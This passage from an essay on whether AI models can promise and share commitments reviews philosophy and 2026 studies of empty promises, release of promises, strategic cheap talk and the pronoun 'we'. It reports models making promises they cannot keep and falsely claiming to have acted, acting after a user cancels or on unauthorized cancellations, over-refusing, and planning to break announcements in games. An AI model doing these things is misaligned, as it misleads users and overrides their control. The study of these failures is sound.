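Levesque and colleagues prove that the duty to tell the other party persists. Suppose the agent privately concludes that the letter can't arrive tonight, and doesn't change its mind. The joint persistent goal is then over, because one party has given up on that outcome. But the agent keeps the goal of making the failure mutually believed until it is. An agent that hits a mail error and stops without telling the other party hasn't done its part, even if it couldn't have fixed the error. The proof assumes that the parties can always eventually reach each other.

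Smith and Cohen show that a request and a confirmation are enough to create a joint persistent goal. The woman and the agent have one if she asks it to send the letter, it confirms, and both know this. If the agent refuses, she is free to drop the goal of having it send the letter. The result depends on sincerity, and a chat model that replies "Sure, I'll send it at eleven" gives a reply in the form of a confirmation without having the goal of sending the letter.

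None of this requires the agent to feel anything. Its beliefs can be entries in a record, its goals can be whatever the program keeps working towards, and acknowledged messages can stand in for mutual belief. Smith and Cohen treat the definitions as a specification for building agents, so the agent doesn't have to reason with the formulas. It is probably better to keep the record in ordinary software around the language model than in the model's own text, because a model can contradict itself from one reply to the next, and the theory assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that it knows what they are.

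Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, built working teams on this theory in the 1990s. His simulated helicopter pilots at first followed coordination plans written for each situation, and the plans kept failing. One commander broke off a fight and flew home without the rest of the company. On another mission, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. A third pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a detour it didn't need. Tambe then gave the agents a general model of teamwork, with about 300 rules that didn't depend on the task, and used it for two helicopter teams and a simulated soccer team. We can explain the pilots' teamwork without supposing that they felt any loyalty.

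The theory needs to be applied carefully to irreversible acts. Levesque and colleagues accept that a party will keep working on the goal even when it suspects that its partner is about to call it off. That is sensible in a convoy, but it would be a bad reason to send the letter at one minute to eleven, while the woman is typing something that might be "stop". The remedy is to make her final go-ahead part of the goal, so that the agent is working towards a letter sent with her approval.

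The definition also doesn't allow for betrayal. If one party loses interest, the third condition fails, which means the two never had a joint persistent goal. For Gilbert, someone who walks off breaks a commitment that still stands. An agent can therefore meet the engineers' definition without being party to a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense.

A chat model without tools can't meet even the engineers' definition for the letter. It never discovers anything about the letter privately, because everything it learns about the evening comes from her. The only useful thing it could tell her is that it will do nothing at eleven.

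### Whether the words count as a promise

Suppose an AI agent writes "I'll send it when you say so" to a user, and is able to send it. Philosophers disagree about whether it has promised her anything.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr 2025) starts from the premise that speech acts create obligations to particular people. If you promise to mow a neighbour's lawn, that neighbour can hold you to it in a way that strangers can't. Löhr imagines a future assistant, "Alexa 2.0", that keeps learning in its owner's home. It "promises" to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, but doesn't. Amazon can't explain the failure. Its technicians find no fault, and the manual had warned that the device would make mistakes while it learned. The owner is entitled to an answer, but nobody seems to owe her one. Löhr calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*.

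The usual way to close the gap is to treat the machine as a proxy. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares it to a girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. Löhr accepts this for purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. He denies that it works for most of what a chatbot produces, and Williams and Bayne object that in an ordinary chat there is no obvious person the chatbot speaks for. Current agents produce both kinds of statement. When an agent emails the resignation letter on the woman's instruction, the letter is clearly her speech act, but when the agent tells *her* "I'll watch for the reply", she obviously isn't the one making the promise.

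Löhr's example depends on a device whose learning nobody can inspect. Many current agents change between tasks mainly through stored notes and settings, which people can read. A log may show that the agent never set up a check for the new product, and the company could then explain the failure and fix it. The owner would then have someone to complain to, but that doesn't mean the company made her the promise.

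Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do. The second option seems more workable than he suggests, since we can still say that the agent produced a sentence that led someone to expect something, and that it did or didn't have the means to bring it about. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens suggests another option, which is to classify utterances as speech acts by what they add to the "conversational score", roughly the running record of a conversation, rather than by what the speaker intended. An agent could then promise without intending anything, though Cousens admits that this means giving up some established views about speech acts.

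Williams and Bayne take a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. In favour, they note that some chatbot outputs have the function of being informative, that chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking and pretending, and that they defend or retract what they have stated. Against this, they consider whether chatbots understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, can track what other people think, and stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She is on the way to asserting something, though she may meet only some of the requirements. They call this *proto-assertion* and think chatbots do it too.

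The idea applies less well to promises. A partly understood report can still be useful, but half a promise is little use to a woman who goes to bed relying on it. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, go further, saying that promising and asserting don't come in degrees at all. The mechanisms behind the words do, however. An agent with a timer and access to her inbox is closer to promising than a chat model is, even if both produce the same sentence.

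Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, rejects the idea. His argument starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn about causes from statistical patterns alone. Church records from Murcia in Spain show that rain was more likely if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This could mean that prayer brings rain, but it fits equally well with people praying during droughts, which tend to end in rain. To choose between these explanations, a system has to start with some causal assumptions, and Tiehen thinks standard language models have none. He argues that they therefore can't understand minds, which requires understanding causes, such as how beliefs and desires lead to action. Making a promise or an assertion requires an understanding of minds because the speaker must intend the hearer to recognize their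 intention. Tiehen concludes that a chatbot can produce the words of a speech act, such as a prayer, without performing it.

Tiehen acknowledges that his argument assumes Pearl's claim about language models, which some researchers dispute, and that some theories of speech acts don't require thoughts about other people's thoughts. He also has to explain why GPT-4, a model from 2023, got 93% of the hardest questions about nested beliefs right in one study he cites, compared with 82% for humans. He answers that a model may do this by learning how words such as "belief" are used with other words, without any grasp of what beliefs do.

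Tiehen's argument is weaker against agents. Pearl's limit applies to a system that only observes. An agent that sends an email, sees it bounce, corrects the address and tries again is intervening and seeing the result, and developers can train models on such data. This doesn't prove that an agent understands its reader, but Tiehen's description of a chatbot as "just sending text out into the world" is a poor description of such an agent.

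Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that a chatbot can't be a cooperative speaker, or make assertions in the full sense, because it can't have the *discursive respect* that cooperative speakers have. Discursive respect means giving proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and acting on it. In a joint activity, he argues, someone who benefits from this respect and doesn't return it is "mooching". You owe a friend an explanation if you walk away while they are in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the tab in the middle of its reply. Almotahari infers that the chatbot can't have had discursive respect for you, because you would then have owed it some in return.

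Almotahari is surely right about the tab, but it is less clear that the rest follows. Closing the tab may be harmless simply because the chatbot can't be hurt, whatever it is disposed to do for the user. He allows that people can speak respectfully to small children and pets without being owed the same in return, although he doesn't count these exchanges as fully cooperative conversations. An agent that reliably puts the woman's aims first might be a similar exception, except that the agent would give more than it received. Halting an agent halfway through a task may leave a mess, but it doesn't seem to wrong the agent any more than closing a tab does.

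Apologies are a harder test for language models than assertions, because a full apology concerns both past and future conduct. Magnus and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of such an apology, which include accepting blame that is one's own to accept, having the right emotions and committing oneself to reform. In October 2024 they began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer it had given the other day had cost them $130. It immediately apologized and asked what the topic had been. They argue that chatbots lack the beliefs, intentions and capacity for planning that a real apology needs, and that doing better next time doesn't show that a chatbot has had a change of heart.

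An agent with memory can do more of the things on the list. If it sends the letter to the wrong person, it can check its log, identify the mistake, and save a rule against repeating it. Magnus and colleagues accept that better systems might credibly signal that they will avoid similar errors. The woman would then have good reason to expect the agent to do better, which is much of what people want from an apology after a practical mistake, but the apology still wouldn't come from anyone who was sorry.

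### When only the person is committed

At ten o'clock the woman reads the chat model's reply, "We're doing this tonight", and types, "OK. Eleven." She means it. By a quarter to eleven she has doubts, but she feels that she would be backing out on someone, although the model is doing nothing to get ready for eleven.

On Bratman's account, she has at most half of a shared intention. She intends that they do it together, but she is relying on an intention the model doesn't have. If she learned this, she would lose her reason to go on as one of a pair, though she might still have reasons of her own to resign.

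On Gilbert's account, the woman and the chatbot have a joint commitment only if the chatbot's words express some readiness to be committed. Otherwise, she can change her mind as freely as about any decision of her own. But if the words do express that readiness, she would need the chatbot's agreement to call off her own resignation, which is hard to accept. A defender could reply that people and chatbots have a standing understanding that the person may stop at any time, much as Patty and Fred did on Fifth Avenue, but then the commitment no longer holds her to anything.

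Searle would say that her we-intention is complete. She is sincere but wrong when she tells her sister "we're sending it at eleven".

There is no joint commitment here on Levesque and colleagues' definition either, because one party's belief that there is one isn't enough. Their theory is most useful for explaining why the mistake could leave her worse off. They argue that it is rational to keep going when you begin to suspect that a joint project has failed, because your partner is committed to telling you if you are wasting your time. The woman may keep going despite her doubts for that reason, taking the model's silence as a sign that all is well. Tambe's helicopters were in the same position when they waited for a report from a scout that had crashed.

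She doesn't seem to owe the model anything. Even if she and the model shared an intention, Bratman wouldn't derive an obligation from it. Löhr is most likely to disagree, because he thinks that what users say to chatbots carries commitments too. If she tells an agent "I'll confirm at eleven" and goes to bed, the agent might then have some claim on her, but it is hard to say what it would lose if she ignored that claim. The view that she owes the model nothing depends on what current systems are like. Almotahari says that if disrespect could harm a model in the way it harms people, his reasoning would count in favour of treating the model as a cooperative partner.

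She should still tell the agent if she changes her mind, because otherwise it might send the letter. She would have the same reason to cancel an email she had scheduled herself. If her sister is waiting up to hear how it went, she owes her sister a call.

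## Promises made by AI models

Suppose the woman with the resignation letter decides to sleep on it and asks the chat model to remind her in the morning. "Sure, I'll remind you tomorrow," it replies, so she doesn't set an alarm. The reply has the form of a promise and she is relying on it, though philosophers disagree about whether a model can promise anything.

### Why a promise binds

The duty to keep a promise is strange because the promisor seems to create it just by speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes David Hume, who compared this to transubstantiation, in which a form of words is supposed to change the nature of an object. Later philosophers have explained the duty in several ways, which lead to different conclusions about the reminder.

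Searle set out in *What Is a Speech Act?* to find the rules for speech acts such as promising. A course summary, *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, lists five rules for promising. The speaker must be talking about their own future act. The listener must want it done, and the speaker must believe this. It must not be obvious to both of them that the speaker would do it anyway. The speaker must intend to do it. Finally, saying the words counts as taking on an obligation.

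The list doesn't include ability, but *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also credits Searle with the point that a promise presupposes a speaker who can perform the act. The rule about intention excludes speakers who know they can't, since nobody can seriously intend what they know to be impossible, but it doesn't exclude speakers who wrongly believe they can. Chat models are often in that position, because developers rarely tell a model whether it will run again after its reply.

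T. M. Scanlon explains promises by the assurance they give. His principle applies when a speaker deliberately leads a listener to expect that the speaker will do something, knows that the listener wants to be sure of it, and aims to give that assurance, and both of them understand all this. The speaker must then do it, unless the listener releases the speaker or there is some special justification for not doing it. On this view, breaking a promise is wrong for much the same reason as deceiving someone.

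A model may not know or aim at anything in the way Scanlon requires, but his account still describes what has gone wrong for the woman: she has been given an assurance that has no basis. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who sees a promise as an invitation to rely on the speaker, would ask whether the woman loses anything by relying on that assurance, as she does if she oversleeps.

Critics say that accounts like Scanlon's are circular. The listener's best reason to trust a promisor is that the promisor is now obligated, but on these accounts the obligation depends on the listener's trust. An agent with a scheduler can avoid this circularity. A user can see the reminder it has set in its task list, so her confidence rests on the timer, whether or not the agent owes her anything.

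Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, thinks people often want promises for the authority they give, and doubts that they want them mainly for information about what will happen. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and Owens says I may want that right for its own sake. This authority is useless to the woman whose reminder was promised by a chat model that can't act overnight, because she can demand the reminder and still not get it. If an agent already follows her instructions, a promise adds little to the authority she has. It adds more when several people can instruct the agent, because then it matters whom it made the promise to.

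Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment. On her definition, as *So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin, 2025) presents it, the two parties are committed to a plan that gives the promisor something to do. Both have to express readiness to commit. If a model tells a user "I'll remind you tomorrow" and she answers "thanks", she has helped to make the commitment, but if she ignores the message, there isn't one.

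Salice and Massin draw on Adolf Reinach, a German philosopher who wrote about promises in 1913, to argue that a promise doesn't always need acceptance and that Gilbert has misidentified its authors. The ordinary view of reminders seems to support this. If an agent volunteers to remind the woman and she falls asleep before reading the offer, it still ought to send the reminder. But the philosopher Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which the recipient must be free to refuse, and that freedom is a useful protection when a chatbot makes promises that nobody asked for.

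### A promise that nothing can carry out

Tang and colleagues avoid most of these disputes by asking the narrower question of whether the system could do what it said it would do. They call a promise *empty* if it is for something after the current turn and nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user. The runtime is the software that determines, among other things, when the model runs.

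They write a commitment as c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. For the reminder, x is the agent, which owes the action to the woman, y. The condition φ is that morning has come, and the action α is reminding her about the letter. The commitment ends early if the release ρ occurs, for instance if she writes that she no longer needs the reminder. The period within which the reminder has to arrive is δ.

The promise is empty if the agent has no way to do α within δ once φ holds. This can happen in three ways:

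- **Capability failure.** The agent has no means of doing the thing at all, as when it says "I'll email you the summary" without an email tool.
- **Temporal failure.** The action falls at a time when the agent won't be running, and it has no scheduler to start it.
- **Agentive failure.** Somebody else would have to act, as in "a colleague will call you back", and the agent has no way to pass on the request.

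Tang and colleagues call a promise *unanchored* if the agent could have kept it by calling a tool in the same turn but didn't. The woman gets no reminder whether the promise is empty or unanchored. Fixing an empty promise takes another tool or more honest wording, while the agent could have avoided an unanchored one by using a tool it already had.

"I'll remind you tomorrow" can therefore be several different things, depending on the system behind it. The classification goes like this:

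1. Check that the sentence commits the agent to a later action. This one does. "I can set reminders" only describes an ability, and "you could set an alarm" leaves the job to her.
2. Find what is supposed to trigger the action. Here it is a time. If the agent had said "send me the letter and I'll check it", her next message would be the trigger, and the agent does run when she writes.
3. Find who is supposed to act. It is the agent itself.
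4. Look for a way to act at that time. A chat model with no tools has none, so the promise is empty, and the failure is temporal. Adding a memory alone doesn't change this.
5. If there is a scheduler, look for a call to it in the same turn. With a call, the promise is anchored. Without one, it is unanchored.

A small change of wording can change how a reply is classified. "Done, reminder set" reports a finished action rather than promising one, so it is a *false action claim* if the agent called no tool. "I'll email you a reminder tomorrow" is a capability failure if the agent has no email tool, even if it has a scheduler. If the agent mainly asks "What time should I remind you?", Tang and colleagues don't count that as a failure, because the agent is waiting for an answer. Their check for anchoring looks only for a call to a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

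### How often models make empty promises

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite this kind of promise, such as requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, messages to deliver later and things to remember for next time. They ran the requests in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only a clock, a calculator and a document search, which don't help a model act later. Each of the other three had those basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff.

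With no tools and no information about their runtime, four small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) made an empty promise in 37.2% of their replies and claimed to have done something they hadn't in another 8.7%, for a combined failure rate of 45.9%. Ministral 3 had the highest rate of the four, at 59.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4% of its replies. It mostly said that it couldn't do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could arrange it.

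The 45.9% failure rate depends on both the grader and the mix of requests. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the replies, including its own, and two people who checked a sample disagreed with many of the failures it had found. Counting all the disputed cases in the models' favour still leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5%. About half the requests came from templates, and these led to many more failures than requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, for which 26.2% of replies failed.

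Empty promises are rare in older chat logs. Tang and colleagues estimate about 0.39 per thousand replies in a sample of conversations from 2023 and 2024, after correcting for false alarms. Few users at that time asked a chatbot to do something later. More people will presumably ask as agents become able to do it, and those using small models without the right tools will get the most empty promises.

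The role a developer gives a model also affects what it promises. When the small models had no tools and played a customer support assistant for an energy company, 27.3% of their commitments were promises that somebody else would act, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. A support agent uses "we" to mean the company, and then promises that colleagues it can't contact will do something.

A scheduler cut the small models' failure rate to 14.8%. Some of the remaining failures were promises that a scheduler can't help with, such as remembering a preference. But the models also left 7.6% of the commitments that needed a tool call unanchored, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Tang and colleagues leave out replies that mainly asked a question.

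They tried three fixes. The one that takes the least computation adds a few facts to the model's instructions, for example that it runs only when the user writes. A *capability card* also tells the model to call the right tool now or say that it can't help. The fix that takes the most computation checks each finished reply and has the model rewrite the ones that fail. The table gives the changes for the small models in percentage points. Over-refusal means turning down a request that the agent could have met.

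| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State the facts** | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| **Capability card** | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| **Check and rewrite** | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts is worth doing for a chat model with no tools, since there is nothing it could wrongly refuse. It barely helps an agent with a scheduler. The card makes models more cautious, so the agent tells some users it can't set a reminder when it can. Rewriting has the best results here, though it raised over-refusal by 5.0 points with a memory tool. It also doesn't change the tool calls, so the woman would learn that no reminder is coming and could set her own alarm, but the agent still wouldn't have set one.

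### Who can cancel the promise

A different problem arises when someone calls off a promise that an agent can keep. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulated office chats. Alice asks a shared assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and it says it will. Later, someone writes that the room isn't needed.

Under their rule, Alice can cancel the promise, and so can anyone she has named or the operator's policy authorizes. Being her colleague or manager isn't enough. If a colleague reports that Alice has changed her mind, the assistant should ask Alice. If a colleague says that Maple is closed on Friday, the assistant should check whether it is, because anyone can supply a fact.

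This is close to Owens's view, in which the promisee has authority over what the promisor does. It fits Gilbert's view less easily, because she holds that neither party can cancel a joint commitment alone. A standing understanding like Patty and Fred's would let Alice cancel alone, and most people probably assume they have one when they ask an assistant for something.

Wei and colleagues built 1,440 episodes from fifteen situations, eight kinds of promise and three wordings, with a short or long wait, and with or without a policy on who may cancel. They used 360 for tuning and scored the other 1,080. An assistant can go wrong by acting after a valid release, or by dropping the promise on the word of someone who has no say. It could avoid either error by always doing the opposite, so only the two rates together are informative. These are the percentages without a policy:

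| Model | Acted after a valid release | Dropped it on the word of someone with no say | Dropped it when nobody had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 67 | 18 | 8 |
| **Gemma-4-12B** | 53 | 19 | 8 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 32 | 61 | 64 |
| **gpt-6-luna** | 21 | 58 | 36 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 4 | 64 | 31 |
| **gpt-6.1-sol** | 0 | 28 | 17 |

The last column matters because a model that forgets a promise looks as if it has obeyed whoever cancelled it. Llama dropped promises just as often when nobody had cancelled them, so its 61% mostly reflects forgetting.

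Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma tended to lose track of cancellations. In a typical run, the assistant agreed not to book the room, then booked it a few messages later when the agenda was final. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol kept track of cancellations but accepted them from anyone. When a colleague told them directly not to book the room, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. Both were more careful with hints, and gpt-6.1-sol usually checked with Alice if a colleague only suggested that she might not need the room.

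In another test, Alice cancelled, and a colleague then wrote that the assistant should go ahead after all. Five of the six models went ahead in at least 67% of runs. The exception, gpt-6.1-sol, went ahead in 8%.

When an act is irreversible, wrongly carrying it out is worse than wrongly dropping it. If the woman's agent drops her resignation letter because her sister told it to, she can still send it the next day. But if she calls it off at a quarter to eleven and the agent sends it at eleven anyway, she can't undo her manager having read it. The promised actions in these tests could all in principle be reversed, so the results don't show whether the models would take more care with a resignation.

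A paragraph of policy on who may cancel a promise helped the larger models, raising the share of episodes handled correctly from 50% to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B. But it didn't stop the smaller models from acting on cancelled promises, and gpt-6-luna did so more often with the policy (49% of runs) than without it (21%).

Reminding a model who it had made a promise to could also backfire. Wei and colleagues added a note to every turn saying that the promise was open and owed to Alice, and they left it unchanged after she released the model. With the note, Gemma still acted on the promise after a valid release in 74% of runs, up from 53%. Adding a line that recorded the release lowered the rate to 32%.

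Five of the models then kept a *ledger*, a running list of promises and what had happened to each. With it, Qwen3.5-9B's rate of acting after a valid release fell from 67% to 6%, and gpt-6-luna's fell to zero. Llama improved much less, because it recorded releases but often ignored them. Without a policy, though, the models recorded other people's cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, and then followed those incorrect entries.

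The ledger and the policy worked best together. With both, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four models also improved, by 4 to 10 percentage points, but those gains could be due to chance. An agent that will send someone's resignation needs a record of whether she still wants it sent and a rule about whose statements can change it.

### Promises broken for gain

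The office assistants had nothing to gain by breaking their word. Economists have long studied speakers who do have something to gain, and call one kind of communication between them *cheap talk*. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as costless and non-binding, with nothing to enforce its truth. It can still be informative if the parties want similar things, and a good record can make it credible. Some engineers use "promise" in a similarly weak sense. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), a promise is a one-sided statement of intent that obliges nobody.

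*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games where players announce a move and then choose one privately. In one game, three players have five tokens each and decide how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. If everyone puts in all five, each ends up with 7.5. If one player announces five but puts in nothing while the others put in all five, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

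Across the games, models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They departed from them in 72.9% of cases when they could gain without hurting the group, and in 38.4% when gaining meant hurting the group.

Calling these broken promises is a stretch. The researchers chose the announcements and told each model that it had made one. They also instructed it to maximize its own payout. In the token game, GPT-5 departed from its announcement 83% of the time. A model that always put in nothing would do so at about the same rate, because only one of the six possible announcements was zero. GPT-5 may therefore have been ignoring the announcement rather than trying to deceive anyone. This fits the models' written explanations, most of which showed little or no awareness of going back on anything.

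Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five players each wrote a private plan, announced a move and then made one. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 61.9% in another. Across the games, GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7% of its announcements, and Llama-4-Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan. Announcing one move while planning another is much closer to a lying promise, although a written plan may not reflect how a model reached its choice.

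Even so, a high rate doesn't always mean anyone lost out. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, groups of Llama players kept announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left everybody better off. By Searle's rules that was never a promise, because nobody wanted the expensive order. One Llama player among four Claude players did badly, however. It tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude players announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. It earned an average of 0.02 a round, while they earned 2.62.

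With experience, the models sometimes became more honest but no more generous. When Claude and GPT played the restaurant game together, they first said they would order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were still ordering the expensive dish but announcing it truthfully.

Shi and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates for systems in ordinary use. The woman's assistant gains nothing by forgetting her reminder. The results matter more if her agent negotiates a severance payment with her employer's agent. She should not resign until the company has signed an agreement, even if its agent has said the money is coming.

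### "I will always be here"

A companion chatbot may tell a lonely user, "I will always be here." No tool could let the chatbot keep this promise. A scheduler can start an agent tomorrow morning, but a company decides whether the model will still be running in five years, and the company may not last that long.

A check like Tang and colleagues' could easily miss the problem. They separately report promises that depend on the user's next message, because the agent does run again when the user writes. "I'll be here whenever you write" is such a promise, and it is true tonight. But "always" makes the period δ endless, and the agent can't keep the service open that long. Like "a colleague will call you back", the promise also requires the company to do the work, and the model can't commit the company.

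People say "always" to each other too, for example at weddings. The philosopher Elizabeth Brake argues that wedding vows can't be promises, because then every divorce would break a promise. Alida Liberman treats vows as a kind of resolution. On that reading, "I will always be here" expresses a firm resolve to stay, and someone who dies young hasn't gone back on it. This doesn't help much when a chatbot says the same words. A husband's resolve strongly affects whether he stays, but the company decides whether to withdraw a model, regardless of the model's resolve.

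Companies do withdraw models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and restored it for paying users within days after many people complained. If a company withdraws a model permanently, what the user has lost depends on what "I" referred to. It could be the trained model, a character that the company can run on a newer model, or a companion who knows the user's history, which a newer model could read from saved conversations. A user who mainly wanted to avoid explaining herself again might be content with a successor that has her old conversations. Another user may find that a successor with the same name replies differently, and feel that the one she knew has gone. Storing the old model wouldn't help her, because she couldn't talk to it.

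Philosophers have written a good deal about promises to the dead, where the promisor remains but nobody is left to hold them to the promise. When a company withdraws a model that has made a promise, the promisee is the one who remains. Owens's account gives her authority over something that no longer runs. On Gilbert's account, if there ever was a joint commitment, one of its two parties is gone. Löhr worries about people who are entitled to an answer from a chatbot when nobody seems to owe them one, and withdrawing the model removes the chatbot as well.

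Scanlon's account gives her a stronger case that she was wronged. The chatbot led her to expect something that mattered to her, and the people who designed it to talk that way may have known this. Any wrong happened when the chatbot said "always", because the assurance was already baseless. A user who loses interest before the model is shut down received the same assurance, though she may never find out that it was baseless.

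A company can make smaller promises it can keep, such as giving users a copy of their conversations and three months' notice before it withdraws a model. If it has made these promises, its chatbot can truthfully tell users about them.

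## What the word "we" does to a listener

English uses the same "we" whether or not it includes the listener. Indonesian has two words, *kita*, which includes the listener, and *kami*, which doesn't, so a chatbot writing in Indonesian has to pick one. In English, the listener has to work out who "we" are from the rest of the sentence, and can get it wrong.

A user can take a language model's "we" in three ways:

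- **The model and the user.** "We should check your notice period before you send that."
- **The model and the company.** "We delete your conversations after thirty days."
- **The model and humanity.** "We all write things at night that we regret in the morning."

Only the first is partner language. The second may be true, because a company can have a policy and its chatbot can report it. The third usually just means "people", but taken literally it includes the model among human beings.

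How a listener interprets "we" can affect what they do next. Suppose a customer disputes a gas bill, and the supplier's chatbot replies, "We can sort this out by Friday." If "we" means the company, she can wait, but if it includes her, she may have something to do, such as sending a meter reading. She can try replacing "we" with "you and I", "the company" or "people" to see which makes sense. Substituting "you and I" is also useful in experiments, because it refers to the same two parties as inclusive "we".

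### Closeness and persistence between people

People in close relationships say "we" more often. In *Language and interpersonal cognition* (2004), Fitzsimons and Kay tested whether the word can also create an impression of closeness. The first of their four studies compared "we" with "she and I". Changing the pronouns led people to see relationships, both their own and other people's, as closer and better. This is good evidence that the word itself matters, though people who feel closer to someone won't necessarily do what that person suggests.

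An inclusive "we" can also backfire. The marketing researchers Sela, Wheeler and Sarial-Abi compared messages that used "we" for a brand and its customer with messages that said "you and" the brand. The "we" helped with existing customers but not with other people. According to Stanford GSB (2012), it could work well for everyone when readers weren't paying much attention, but when they thought carefully, it had to fit the relationship they expected with the company. If chatbots are similar, "we" may please someone who has talked to the same one for months but put off someone asking it a first question.

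Another set of experiments, reported in *Cues of working together fuel intrinsic motivation* (Carr and Walton, 2014), looked at how people behaved when they worked alone on a hard puzzle after meeting in a small group. According to *Stanford research shows that working together boosts motivation* (Parker, 2014), the researchers told some participants that they would work on the puzzle "together", and then gave them a tip that seemed to come from another participant. They told the others only that each person would work on the puzzle, and the same tip came from the researchers.

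The "together" group kept going 48% to 64% longer, found the puzzle more interesting and did better at it. People whom the researchers encouraged to think about how their interest in the puzzle related to their own values chose to do 53% more related tasks one to two weeks later. The Shanker Institute's *Feeling Socially Connected Fuels Intrinsic Motivation And Engagement* describes a similar result with children, who persisted longer at a task on their own when they felt part of a joint effort.

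These effects are large, but they can't all be attributed to the word "together", because the source of the tip also changed. The "together" group heard from someone who was apparently struggling with the same puzzle, while the other group heard from researchers who weren't solving it. A chat model that advises a woman on her resignation is in the researchers' position, since it has no job to leave. If it says "we're in this together", it is claiming to be in the fellow participant's position.

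Walton attributed the extra persistence to enjoyment, not obligation, so it differs from the pressure people feel to follow through on a shared plan. Either the enjoyment or the pressure could keep the woman at her keyboard. Persistence is useful with a puzzle, but at a quarter to eleven she might do better to stop and think.

### When "we" means the company

Customer service staff often say "we", and their managers prefer it. Packard, Moore and McFerran (2018), in *(I'm) Happy to Help (You)*, emailed 40 large online retailers with made-up questions. Every reply contained a "we", and fewer than half contained an "I". Independent judges found that none of the uses of "we" included the customer. When the researchers showed 67 customer service managers the same reply written with "I" and with "we", 92% preferred "we".

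Customers preferred "I". The table gives average scores out of seven from three experiments. The first row shows satisfaction with the employee, and the others combine satisfaction with willingness to buy from the company.

| What participants read | "I" | "We" | No pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real replies from six retailers, with "we" changed to "I" for some readers** | 5.32 | 4.48 | not tested |
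| **A reply about a late order** | 5.19 | 4.01 | 4.38 |
| **A shop assistant offering to help find jeans** | 6.04 | 5.57 | not tested |
| **The same assistant, described as understanding and helpful** | 5.96 | 6.09 | not tested |

The second row shows that "we" did no better than leaving the pronoun out ("Happy to help!"), and the small gap could be due to chance. The benefit came from "I", which made customers think that the employee cared more about them and was doing more on their behalf. In the last row the benefit disappears, because readers already had better evidence that the assistant cared.

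Packard and colleagues also looked at 1,277 email exchanges between a retailer and its customers. Customers spent more in the 90 days after receiving replies with more "I" in them, even allowing for their earlier spending. The amount of "we" made no measurable difference. The study was observational, so it can't show that "I" caused the extra spending, but the results agree with the experiments.

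It doesn't follow that chatbots should say "I" more. "I'll take care of that" reassures a customer because it names somebody who will act. If the chatbot can't act, the promise is as empty as "we'll take care of that", and the customer is probably more likely to rely on it. Packard and colleagues expected that an inclusive "we", meaning both employee and customer, might help, but they didn't test it.

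### When a chatbot says "we"

An older study of chatbots seems to point the other way. In *Chatbots language design*, Chaves, Egbert and colleagues (2021) asked 178 people in March 2020 to choose between two human-written versions of a tourist chatbot's answers, such as "There are 50 miles of trails within Flagstaff" and "We have 50 miles of trails within Flagstaff". Chaves and colleagues concluded that people liked a chatbot to use the first person and preferred "we" to "I". In a small follow-up session, one person found "we" more personable, and another felt that a chatbot saying "I" was trying to trick them into thinking it had opinions.

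The evidence for this preference is thin. The statistical analysis counted "I" and "we" as a single feature, so the case for "we" depends on indirect reasoning and a few comments. It is even doubtful that people preferred the first person. The analysis subtracted the number of pronouns in the rewritten answer from the number in the original, and by that formula the published result seems to mean that people preferred *fewer* of them. In any case, a tourist office's "we" refers to the office or the town, not the visitor.

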